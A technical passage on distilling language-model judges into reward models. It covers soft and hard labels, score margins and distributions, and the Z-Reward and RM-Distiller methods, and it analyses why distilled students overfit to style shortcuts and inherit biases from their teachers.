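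### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label records only the winner. If d = r_A − r_B is the student's score gap and the judge chose A, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log\sigma(d)$$

This loss can work well on a modest budget. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) used it to train 3-billion-parameter reward models on 20,000 pairs from two existing collections, Prometheus and JudgeLM. Some models learned from GPT-4's original labels and others from the verdicts of programs distilled from a language-model judge. The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much in API fees. A student trained on them reached 92.2% on new Prometheus pairs. On RewardBench, which was unfamiliar data, the students' average scores were 3.6 and 4.05 points higher than with GPT-4's labels, so a stronger labeller does not guarantee a better student.

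A soft label keeps the probability q. The matching loss is cross-entropy, which weights the loss for each possible winner by how likely the judge considers it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Setting the derivative, σ(d) − q, to zero shows that the loss is lowest when the student's own probability equals q:

$$\sigma(d) = q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

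The judge preferred A in eight of ten samples, so q = 0.8 and the ideal gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A majority vote would turn the same samples into a hard label for A. The table compares the two losses as the student's gap widens.

| Score gap d | Student's probability for A | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
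| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.079 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.818 |

Under the hard label, a student that moves from a gap of 1.39 to a gap of 4 lowers its loss from 0.223 to 0.018, although it is now 98% sure about a pair on which the judge was divided. Under the soft label, the same move raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.818. The reason is that −log σ(−d) equals −log σ(d) + d, so the soft loss is the hard loss plus a penalty that grows with the gap:

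$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} + (1-q)\,d$$

The derivative also explains why soft labels closer to 0.5 automatically get less weight. At the start of training, when the gap d is near zero, the gradient with respect to d has a magnitude of about 0.5 for a hard label, 0.3 for a soft label of 0.8, and 0.05 for a soft label of 0.55. For a label of exactly 0.5, the gradient is near zero at first, but if d later moves away from zero, the gradient pushes it back.

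The loss of information comes more from taking the majority vote than from using hard labels. If the developer trains on all ten verdicts as separate hard-labelled examples, eight for A and two for B, their average loss equals the soft-label loss. The soft label gives the same result with a tenth of the training examples.

The soft-label loss never reaches zero, even when the model fits the labels perfectly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that cross-entropy on soft labels equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, plus the entropy of the label, which training can't change. For q = 0.8 the entropy is 0.500, so a loss of 0.500 is a perfect fit. Raw losses from a hard-label run and a soft-label run therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

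Losses other than cross-entropy are also suitable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tries to reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. It uses the squared error (σ(d) − q)² and notes that any proper loss would work, meaning any loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one.

The 0.8 target measures how consistently the judge chose A, but a judge can be consistently wrong. If independently labelled pilot pairs show that the judge is right only 65% of the time when it splits eight to two, a better label is 0.65, with an ideal gap of 0.62. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) makes this kind of correction for judges that give scores. It converts the difference s between two scores into a probability σ(βs) and fits the constant β so that the probabilities match human choices. With β = 0.5, a lead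 of 1.5 points becomes a label of 0.68. These soft labels produced more accurate rankings than hard ones at every annotation budget, with the largest advantage when labels were scarce. The experiment fitted the same Bradley-Terry formula, but used it to rank chatbots rather than to train a reward model.

### Constitutional AI and clamped labels

Soft labels from a judge go back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's method for training a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. A language model received a conversation, two possible replies and a multiple-choice question, such as which reply was less harmful. The team normalised the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and used the results as training targets for a reward model. They wrote 16 versions of the question, called principles, and drew one at random for each pair, because varying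 the principle made the reward model more robust. The final training set combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues got "much better results" with soft labels than with hard ones, which they attribute to the model's probabilities being fairly well calibrated. They judged the results by the quality of the trained chatbot's replies and give no figures for the difference.

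The team then let the judge reason step by step before answering, and the probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1 because the reasoning had already stated a choice. A target of 0.99 requires a score gap of 4.6, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Sampling several chains of reasoning per pair would have produced usable probabilities, but the team chose a fix that took less computation. They clamped the probabilities, raising any value below a lower limit to that limit and reducing any value above an upper limit to that limit. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more.

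With labels clamped between 40% and 60%, the ideal gap between the student's scores for two replies is at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Almost every probability was close to 0 or 1 before clamping, so nearly every label must have ended up at one of the two limits. The clamped labels were therefore hard labels with a cap on the student's confidence, and they no longer distinguished clear cases from doubtful ones. Clamping is reasonable when a developer can generate only one reasoning trace per pair, but repeated sampling preserves more information about the judge's preferences.

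### Score margins

Judges that grade answers also indicate how much better one is. If the judge gives A an 8 and B a 6.5, the margin m is 1.5, and squared error trains the student to reproduce it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = (r_A - r_B - m)^2$$

The loss is zero at a gap of 1.5 and rises on both sides. It also penalizes large errors much more than cross-entropy does. For a student with a gap of 4 and a target of 1.39, the gradient towards the target is 5.2 with squared error and 0.18 with the soft label, so a single badly wrong grade can do more damage. RM-Distiller, covered in the next section, also takes margins from its teacher.

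A margin fixes only the difference between two scores. Training on each grade separately, with the loss (r_A − s_A)² + (r_B − s_B)², also fixes the additive constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves open, so scores can be compared with a cutoff. In *Thinking with DistilQwen*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to predict a large teacher's ratings of how wordy and how difficult a piece of reasoning was. They needed absolute scores because they penalised a policy whenever a predicted rating fell outside a chosen range.

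Margins can also be built into the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared ways to do this, using the same prompts and answers for every method and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. Here d is the winner's lead, m is the strength of the human preference from 1 to 3, and s is a human helpfulness rating. The last column shows the results when Bradley-Terry training started from the regression model instead of the base model.

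| Method | Loss | RewardBench, from base model | RewardBench, from regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BT | −log σ(d) | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| BT with margin | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled BT | −m log σ(d) | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness | (r − s)² | 93.0% | |

Scaled BT works like repeating the clearest pairs in the training data. The margin version shifts the loss so that the student must score the preferred response m points higher to reach the loss it would otherwise have at a tie. Neither version limits the gap between the two scores, since both losses keep falling as it widens. Using the strength of each preference seems to help, but the results in the table differ by at most 2.2 points on one benchmark, and careful human ratings are probably more reliable than a judge's grades.

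### Distributions over scores

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to every grade, and the student can learn all of them. If q_T(s) is the teacher's probability for grade s and q_φ(s) is the student's, the loss is the KL divergence, and the reward r is the mean of the student's distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_s q_T(s)\log\frac{q_T(s)}{q_\phi(s)}, \qquad r = \sum_s s\,q_\phi(s)$$

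Suppose the teacher assigns grades 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for answer A, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for answer B. The most likely grade is 4 for both, so a judge that prints its grade would score them equally, but the mean grades are 4.2 for A and 3.8 for B.

Such ties are common. Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges grade RewardBench answers on a nine-point scale without explanations, and found that the most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. On those pairs, the mean still picked the better answer 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, counting its own ties as half right. Across all their settings, the mean beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. Yasunaga and colleagues report a larger gain, 17 points on RewardBench, from replacing a whole-number grade with the mean. Before distilling a judge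 that gives grades, a developer should save the probability of each grade if the provider exposes it.

A pair of distributions can also produce a soft label. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the two grades as independent random draws and adds up the cases in which A's grade is higher:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} q_A(s)\sum_{t<s} q_B(t)$$

In the example, A wins with probability 0.45, B wins with probability 0.13, and they tie with probability 0.42. Splitting the tie probability evenly gives A a soft label of 0.66. The paper trains a reward model this way from ordinary preference pairs, without a teacher. It also shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which each score follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve of fixed shape.

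Taking the mean discards the spread, so an answer that is certain to get a 4 earns the same reward as one with equal chances of a 3 and a 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi subtracted a penalty for downside risk, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 79.9%. Ignoring the spread therefore appears to reduce accuracy only slightly when choosing between two answers.

### Distilled rewards and direct scoring

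Lee and colleagues tested what a policy loses when a distilled reward model replaces the judge. They trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a small model, PaLM 2 XS, as the judge for both. For the first policy, the judge labelled pairs of summaries, and a reward model of the same size was trained on the soft labels and then supplied the rewards. For the second, the judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the mean of its probability distribution over the ratings, rescaled to between −1 and 1. A pairwise judge would have needed an extra step during policy training to convert its comparisons into rewards.

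Human raters preferred the directly scored policy to the starting model in 74% of comparisons, and preferred the distilled policy to the starting model in 68%. When raters compared the two policies' summaries, they chose the directly scored policy's 60% of the time. Summary length explained part of these preferences, and a statistical correction for it lowered the three figures to 65%, 59% and 56%.

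The authors suggest two causes, information lost in distillation and a reward model that went stale. Their accuracy figures offer little support for the first. The reward model agreed with 66.4% of human preferences and the judge itself with 62.7%, although they measured these on different sets of pairs. Accuracy also may not predict policy quality, since in another of their experiments the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. The question format could also explain the result, because one judge compared pairs and the other graded single summaries.

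The experiment gives good reason for caution, but it tested distillation where it is least useful. The judge was no larger than the reward model and generated only a score, so running it directly took about as much compute. Direct scoring with a large reasoning judge would also avoid staleness, but it would take far more compute.

### Z-Reward: learning the score without the reasoning

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) distilled a teacher that reasons at length. Their models score images generated from a text prompt. Human annotators rated images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well they matched the prompt. The annotators used a guide with 15 to 20 example images for every whole-number score on each quality. The example images alone would take about 307,000 tokens, too many to include with every request, so the models had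 to learn the scale through training.

The teacher, based on Qwen3.5-27B, reads the prompt and the image, writes its reasoning and then predicts a distribution over scores. The team trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when the predicted mean was close to the human score and when the score gap between two images for the same prompt matched the gap in human scores. They also trained the distribution and the gap directly with supervised losses. They rejected the Bradley-Terry loss for the gap because it would keep pushing the two scores apart after both matched the human ratings.

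The teacher then scored a collection of images. The student, based on Qwen3.5-9B, received the same prompts and images without the teacher's reasoning, and learned to predict the teacher's distribution using the KL loss above. In use, the student produces the distribution in a single step, and the mean of that distribution is the reward.

Leaving out the reasoning has a useful mathematical consequence. The teacher's distribution depends on its reasoning trace ρ, but the student's can't, so the best the student can do is match the average over traces:

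$$q_\phi^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[q_T(s \mid \rho)\big]$$

If half of the teacher's traces for an image would lead to a 3 and half to a 5, the ideal student assigns a probability of one half to each. In principle, this is the same average a developer would get by sampling the teacher many times. The student can approximate it from one trace per image if the training set contains enough similar images. Averaging overconfident distributions from different traces also produces a more cautious one, which reduces the problem that led to clamping in *Constitutional AI*.

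The next table shows how often each model chose the image that people preferred from two images for the same prompt. In clear pairs, the human scores differ by more than half a point.

| Model | Writes reasoning | All pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | yes | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| 27B, fine-tuned on human scores | no | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| 9B student | no | 88.6% | 98.0% |
| 9B, trained by the teacher's method | yes | 84.0% | 96.0% |
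| 9B, trained to reason with the teacher's feedback | yes | 83.1% | 96.4% |
| 9B, fine-tuned on human scores | no | 74.6% | 84.0% |

The student scored one point below its teacher and kept 94% of the teacher's lead over a 9B model fine-tuned directly on human scores. It generates one token, yet it was more accurate than both 9B models that reason, which average about 750 tokens. Jin and colleagues argue that a 9B model can learn the teacher's conclusions directly but cannot find good lines of reasoning by itself, which limits how much it can gain from feedback on its own attempts.

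It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reasoning. The teacher writes out its reasoning, but it also differs from the fine-tuned 27B model in its reinforcement learning and extra losses, and the team did not train a teacher with the same losses and no reasoning. They also acknowledge that the teacher's score sometimes depends more on the direct supervision than on its written reasoning.

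The student was good enough to train an image generator. On 400 new prompts, annotators compared images from the generator before and after training. The trained version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 41.3 percentage points.

All of this evidence comes from images, and the accuracy figures come from the authors' own in-distribution test set. They expect the method to work for text but have not tried it, and text may well be harder. A single pass might be enough to notice a hand with six fingers, but a model found the mistake in the cable-bill problem only by working through the arithmetic step by step.

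## Overfitting in the scalar student: causes, signs and remedies

Z-Reward's student stayed within a point of its teacher on new images from the same sources as its training data, but a text student can do well on one kind of pair and fail badly on another. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained a plain BT student on GPT-4o's verdicts in *RM-Distiller* (2026). It scored 91.9% on the easy pairs of RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and 13.6% on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer does.

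The training set began with 10,000 prompts from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of preference pairs. Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt. GPT-4o then scored two randomly chosen answers from 1 to 10 without giving a rationale, and the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a scalar head.

### What a score of 13.6% means

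A student guessing at random would get about half of the hard pairs right, within about three points on a test of this size. This one got 86.4% of them wrong, so its scores must depend on something that differs systematically between the correct and incorrect answers. Style is the obvious candidate because RM-Bench varies it. For the benchmark's chat questions, Liu and colleagues report an average of 40 tokens for a concise correct answer and 489 for an incorrect one with full detail and formatting.

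A simple model gives a rough measure of the shortcut. Suppose that style alone decides a share s of the student's verdicts, and that the student judges the rest on content with accuracy a. Then

$$\text{easy} = s + (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{hard} = (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{easy} - \text{hard} = s$$

For the plain BT student, s is 0.783 and a is 0.136 / 0.217, or 0.63. Only a should matter on normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, and the student's measured accuracy on those pairs was close to it, at 62.3%. For the other models in the table below, the errors are larger, at about four to six points.

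| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 69.6% | 49.4% | 34.3% | 35.3 |
| Plain BT student, 1,000 prompts | 86.2% | 47.8% | 10.3% | 75.9 |
| Plain BT student, 10,000 prompts | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% | 78.3 |
| Plain BT student, Skywork's own pairs and labels | 81.7% | 64.5% | 43.2% | 38.5 |

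The teacher also leans towards elaborate answers, but the student's gap is more than twice as large as both the teacher's and that of the student's own backbone before training. These comparisons are approximate because prompted judges can give ties and scalar models almost never do, but a difference of 40 points is too large for ties to explain.

### Pairs that differ in style as well as quality

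The last row of the table suggests that much of the problem lies in the choice of pairs. The same backbone and loss gave a gap of 38.5 points when trained on Skywork's curated pairs instead of answers from four different models. When answers come from different models, the better one is often also longer or more neatly formatted. Either property then predicts the label, and length is much easier to detect than a factual error. But the labels also changed, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the pairs.

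Even a modest imbalance in the training data can teach a reward model to prefer longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer wins in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data develop a strong correlation between length and reward.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness), then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because both versions were rewrites, side effects of rewriting were less likely to distort the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For every reward model, the team calculated a skew rate, which is how often the model prefers the exaggerated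 version, and a miscalibration rate, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

A high skew rate, meaning that a reward model usually prefers the version with a given feature, does not by itself prove a bias. Four reward models trained on Skywork data preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of pairs. This disagreement rate, called miscalibration, exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and averaged 39.4% over all five features. The presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

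The team also found the likely source of these biases in the training data. When only one of two Skywork answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The team then added training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. Further training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, a modest gain given that they target known biases directly. RewardBench accuracy stayed roughly the same.

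### Too few examples

With only 1,000 training prompts, the plain BT student already preferred the elaborate style on most pairs, but it was no better than guessing on normal pairs. Training on 10,000 prompts raised accuracy by 14.5 points on normal pairs but by only 3.3 points on hard ones. The student evidently learned the style shortcut before it learned to judge content, so more labels of the same kind improve its judgement but do little to reduce its reliance on the shortcut.

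### Loss of the backbone's language knowledge

A scalar student starts with a pretrained backbone and a scalar head whose weights w are random. For the winning answer, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the backbone's final vector h is (σ(d) − 1)w, where d is the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's. The first updates therefore push the backbone's features in a random direction, which can damage features learned from far more text than the preference data contain.

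Freezing the backbone prevents the damage but works poorly. In Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, a frozen 2-billion-parameter model with a new trainable head did worse than ordinary training on every test. Their remedy, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the original language-model head beside the scalar head and trains both from the same internal vectors. The simplest version rewards the language head for making the winning answer more likely:

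$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Here π(y_w | x) is the probability that the language head gives to the winning answer, and the constants α and β set the strength of the extra term. The backbone can no longer lower the total loss by discarding everything except what predicts preference. The language head isn't needed for scoring, so the finished model is as fast as a plain reward model.

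The table compares GRM with a plain BT model and with an ensemble that combines the scores of three reward models. The training data comes from Unified-Feedback, so only the other two tests are out-of-distribution. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench here consists of human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
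|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Plain BT | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Plain BT | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the plain model trained on ten times as many on both out-of-distribution tests, though the plain model scored slightly higher in-distribution. A developer who tested only on new pairs from the training source would therefore miss most of GRM's benefit.

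The damage varies between backbones. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two generative judges on the same human preference data to output only a verdict. RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.8% to 54.6% for Llama-3-8B and rose from 77.4% to 83.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. A plain BT model with the same Llama backbone, trained on the same data, reached 83.9%, so the data were good enough to learn from.

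### Biases copied from the teacher

The causes so far make a student worse than its teacher, but a student that reproduces its teacher's verdicts can also inherit its mistakes, such as the common tendency of judges to prefer their own writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter judge on assessments by GPT-4 and, separately, by the weaker GPT-3.5. They tested both students on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, following instructions to go off topic, leave things out or include factual errors.

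GPT-4 was the better teacher on ordinary tests, but on these pairs its student was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for GPT-3.5's student. With a second training set, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so both students had learned to prefer polished but faulty answers, and using GPT-4 as the teacher made this worse.

The team then kept only the training pairs on which the two teachers had given the same verdict. The student taught by GPT-4 still did worse. The gap was 5.0 points, down from 8.7, on one training set and 7.3 points, up from 6.1, on the other. Since the verdicts were identical, the remaining difference must come from the written explanations, which contained praise for features typical of GPT-4's own answers, such as depth and extensive citation. A scalar student trained only on verdicts avoids the bias in the explanations but still inherits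 any bias in the verdicts.

The paper's remedy is to have a second model, the assistant, label the same pairs as the teacher. The developer trains an auxiliary model on the pairs where teacher and assistant agree, then discards every pair in which the auxiliary model doesn't rate the labelled winner clearly higher. This works only if the assistant doesn't share the teacher's preferences.

The same problem affects testing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour models trained on text from a related model. Its leakage score averaged 19.3% when the model that generated the training text was derived from the judge, 8.9% when the two were from the same model family, and 2.8% when they were from different families. A developer should therefore not use the teacher, or a closely related model, to judge whether the distilled reward model has produced a better policy.

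### Answers that lie close together in representation space

The Bradley-Terry loss has a weakness that would remain even if every label were right. The first section gave the gradient with respect to the score gap, which depends only on how wrong the student is. The gradient with respect to the weights has another factor, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out. The score is a linear function of the final vector, r = wᵀh + b, so the gradient for the head is

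$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = (\sigma(d)-1)(h_w - h_l), \qquad \|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = \big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The second factor is the distance between the two answers in representation space. This formula is exact for the head. For the backbone, the paper derives an upper bound that also grows with the distance, assuming the network is smooth.

A pair that the student already ranks correctly can change the head more than a pair it ranks wrongly, if its vectors are farther apart. The superposition and entanglement answers, for example, differ in one word. If their vectors are 2 units apart and the student ranks them wrongly, with d = −0.5, the error factor is 0.62 and the gradient has size 1.2. If the vectors for a refusal and a long harmful answer are 20 units apart and the student ranks them correctly, with d = 2, the error factor is only 0.12, but the gradient has size 2.4,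 twice that of the first pair.

Xie and colleagues checked the effect on real pairs. Among pairs with almost the same prediction error, gradients grew with distance. RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake, were the closest together and produced the smallest gradients. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\|h_w-h_l\|+\epsilon}\,\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

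The running average μ of recent distances keeps the typical weight near 1, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training treats the whole fraction as a constant, so the student can't lower its loss by moving the answers apart.

With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, RewardBench accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.6%, and accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7%. The average also rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in three other combinations of backbone and data. On RM-Bench, hard-pair accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5%. Without the running average, RewardBench accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below plain BT. Ordinary gradient clipping, which caps very large updates, reached 72.7%.

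NormBT is very easy to try, but it gives more weight to close pairs, on which a judge's verdicts may well be least reliable. The NormBT paper's argument for the method assumes carefully curated data. When the labels come from a judge, it would be safer to check the judge's accuracy on close pairs first.

### The three remedies in RM-Distiller

*RM-Distiller* takes on several of these causes together by asking the teacher for more than a verdict.

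The team first changed the pairs. GPT-4o writes its own answer to the prompt, compares the losing answer with it, explains what is wrong with the losing answer, and then corrects it with as few changes as possible. In one example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list L. The losing answer gives L[0], and the corrected version is the same sentence with L[-1]. Length and formatting barely differ, so neither can be the reason one version is better.

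The teacher must also grade the corrected answer. When it graded two nearly identical answers without context, it often gave them equal or almost equal scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore show it the history of the correction and the losing answer's earlier grade, and ask for a new grade on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, this raised the student's RewardBench accuracy from 75.8% to 78.7%. They keep a corrected pair only if the teacher changed something and raised the grade by more than 3 points:

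$$\text{dist}(y_w^*, y_l) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_T(x,y_w^*) - s_T(x,y_l) > 3$$

Here y_w* is the corrected answer, y_l the losing one, s_T the teacher's grade and dist the number of edits. Thresholds from 1 to 4 gave similar results. The final training set combines the corrected pairs with the original ones. The teacher may grade its own corrections too generously, which would make the margins too wide.

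The main loss, L_margin in the formula below, is the margin regression loss from the previous section. Its target is the difference between the teacher's two grades.

The last addition is a language-modelling term, which extends the idea behind GRM. The student keeps its language head and learns to reproduce the teacher's own answer y_T, which has N tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[-\alpha \log P_\phi(y_T^t) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_T \,\|\, P_\phi\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

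P_φ and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The α term trains the student on the words of the answer, and the β term trains it on the teacher's whole distribution at each position. The β term requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary shared by both models, so it is zero with GPT-4o as the teacher. With Qwen3-14B, α and β are both 0.2. Training took about three GPU-hours in total.

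### What each remedy changed

Zhou and colleagues added the remedies one at a time.

| Teacher | Student | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain BT | 70.3% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| | + margin regression | 72.7% | 90.9% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| | + minimally edited pairs | 76.8% | 79.8% | 61.8% | 34.6% |
| | + language modelling | 79.5% | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |
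| Qwen3-14B | Plain BT | 71.8% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
| | + margin regression | 75.7% | 89.6% | 63.4% | 25.3% |
| | + minimally edited pairs | 78.7% | 88.8% | 65.4% | 30.3% |
| | + language modelling | 80.2% | 87.2% | 66.3% | 34.6% |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the edited pairs raised hard-pair accuracy by 15.6 points, lowered easy-pair accuracy by 11.1 and left normal-pair accuracy unchanged. This is consistent with the edited pairs weakening the style shortcut without teaching the student much more about content. The language-modelling term, by contrast, raised normal-pair accuracy by 3 points and slightly lowered hard-pair accuracy.

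That last step depends on a well-chosen weight. At α = 0.3 instead of 0.2, RewardBench accuracy was 76.0%, slightly lower than without the term. The team compared weights on the same benchmarks it reports results on, so the final figures are probably a little optimistic.

Even with all three remedies, hard-pair accuracy reaches only 32.2% with GPT-4o as the teacher and 34.6% with Qwen3-14B. Both are far below chance and not meaningfully better than the 34.3% that the backbone scored when prompted to judge. The plain BT student trained on Skywork's own pairs reached 43.2%. The full method with GPT-4o, trained on the same data, scored 42.0% on hard pairs, although its RewardBench accuracy was ten points higher than plain BT's. A developer who can get well-matched, carefully labelled pairs should probably start by training plain BT on them.

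The benefit is largest when data are scarce. With 1,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the teacher, plain BT scored 50.3% on RewardBench, while *RM-Distiller* scored 76.1%, more than plain BT scored with 10,000 prompts. With Qwen3-14B, plain BT scored 64.6% and *RM-Distiller* 76.4% on 1,000 prompts.

On EvalBiasBench, a small test built around known judge biases, GPT-4o's plain student scored 30.0%, below the untrained backbone's 44.4%. The full method raised the student's score to 57.5%, while the teacher scored 70.0%. Most of the gain came from a few categories. On prompts that refer to a text the user forgot to include, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 69.2%. On pairs designed to expose a preference for length, it rose only from 5.9% to 17.7%, or from one to three correct answers out of 17.

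On IFBench, which tests whether a judge notices violated instructions, the *RM-Distiller* students outscored their teachers. GPT-4o scored 50.8%, its plain student 50.2% and its *RM-Distiller* student 57.9%. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the scores were 54.2%, 52.5% and 57.7%. This is plausible because the teacher wrote the edited pairs and so knew which version was the correction, and correcting an answer can be easier than spotting the better of two finished ones. Both teachers also judged without writing out any reasoning.

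### Training a policy with the distilled model

Zhou and colleagues used each student of GPT-4o to train Llama-3-8B with three reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DAPO) and two sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length, the model won 8.9% of comparisons before this training. The plain BT student raised this to 13.8–18.3%, and *RM-Distiller* to 16.2–20.5%. Across the six combinations of algorithm and prompts, *RM-Distiller* led by 1.9 to 2.7 points. Switching from PPO to GRPO with the plain student made a larger difference, a gain of about 4 points.

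GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge in these evaluations. Both students learned from its grades, but *RM-Distiller* also trained on answers that GPT-4o had written or corrected, so GPT-4o's preference for its own style could account for some of *RM-Distiller*'s lead. A separate test avoided this problem by having five human experts score customer-service replies from 1 to 5 on 1,000 test cases. The average was 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 with the plain BT student and 3.5 with *RM-Distiller*. The 0.1 difference between the two students is small, though the paper describes it as a large margin.

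### Judges that work only on their training task

Generative judges overfit in similar ways, so the scalar head is not the only cause. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters, most of which were trained on GPT models' assessments. JudgeLM-7B was right 82.4% of the time on its own test set, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. On multi-turn conversations, which none of the four judges had trained on, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

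A change of format could reduce accuracy even more. Prometheus-13B was trained to grade single answers, and on its own test its grades matched the reference grades better than GPT-4's did. When it had to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right 24.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the two grades were compared. On the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong answer looks better on the surface, every fine-tuned judge scored below 50%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

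To find the reason, the team trained three models on JudgeLM's data. The first generated its verdict as text, the second used the same backbone with a classification head, and the third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of the size. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively, and their predictions were much closer to each other's than to GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a single task had turned the judges into "task-specific classifiers". If a small classifier can match a much larger student on the developer's own test set, that test probably doesn't measure general judgement.

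These judges date from 2023, and newer backbones may generalize better. The IFBench result shows that a student can exceed its teacher on an unfamiliar test, but this required specially constructed pairs. Plain students of the same teachers did slightly worse than the teachers.

### Reweighting pairs and copying attention

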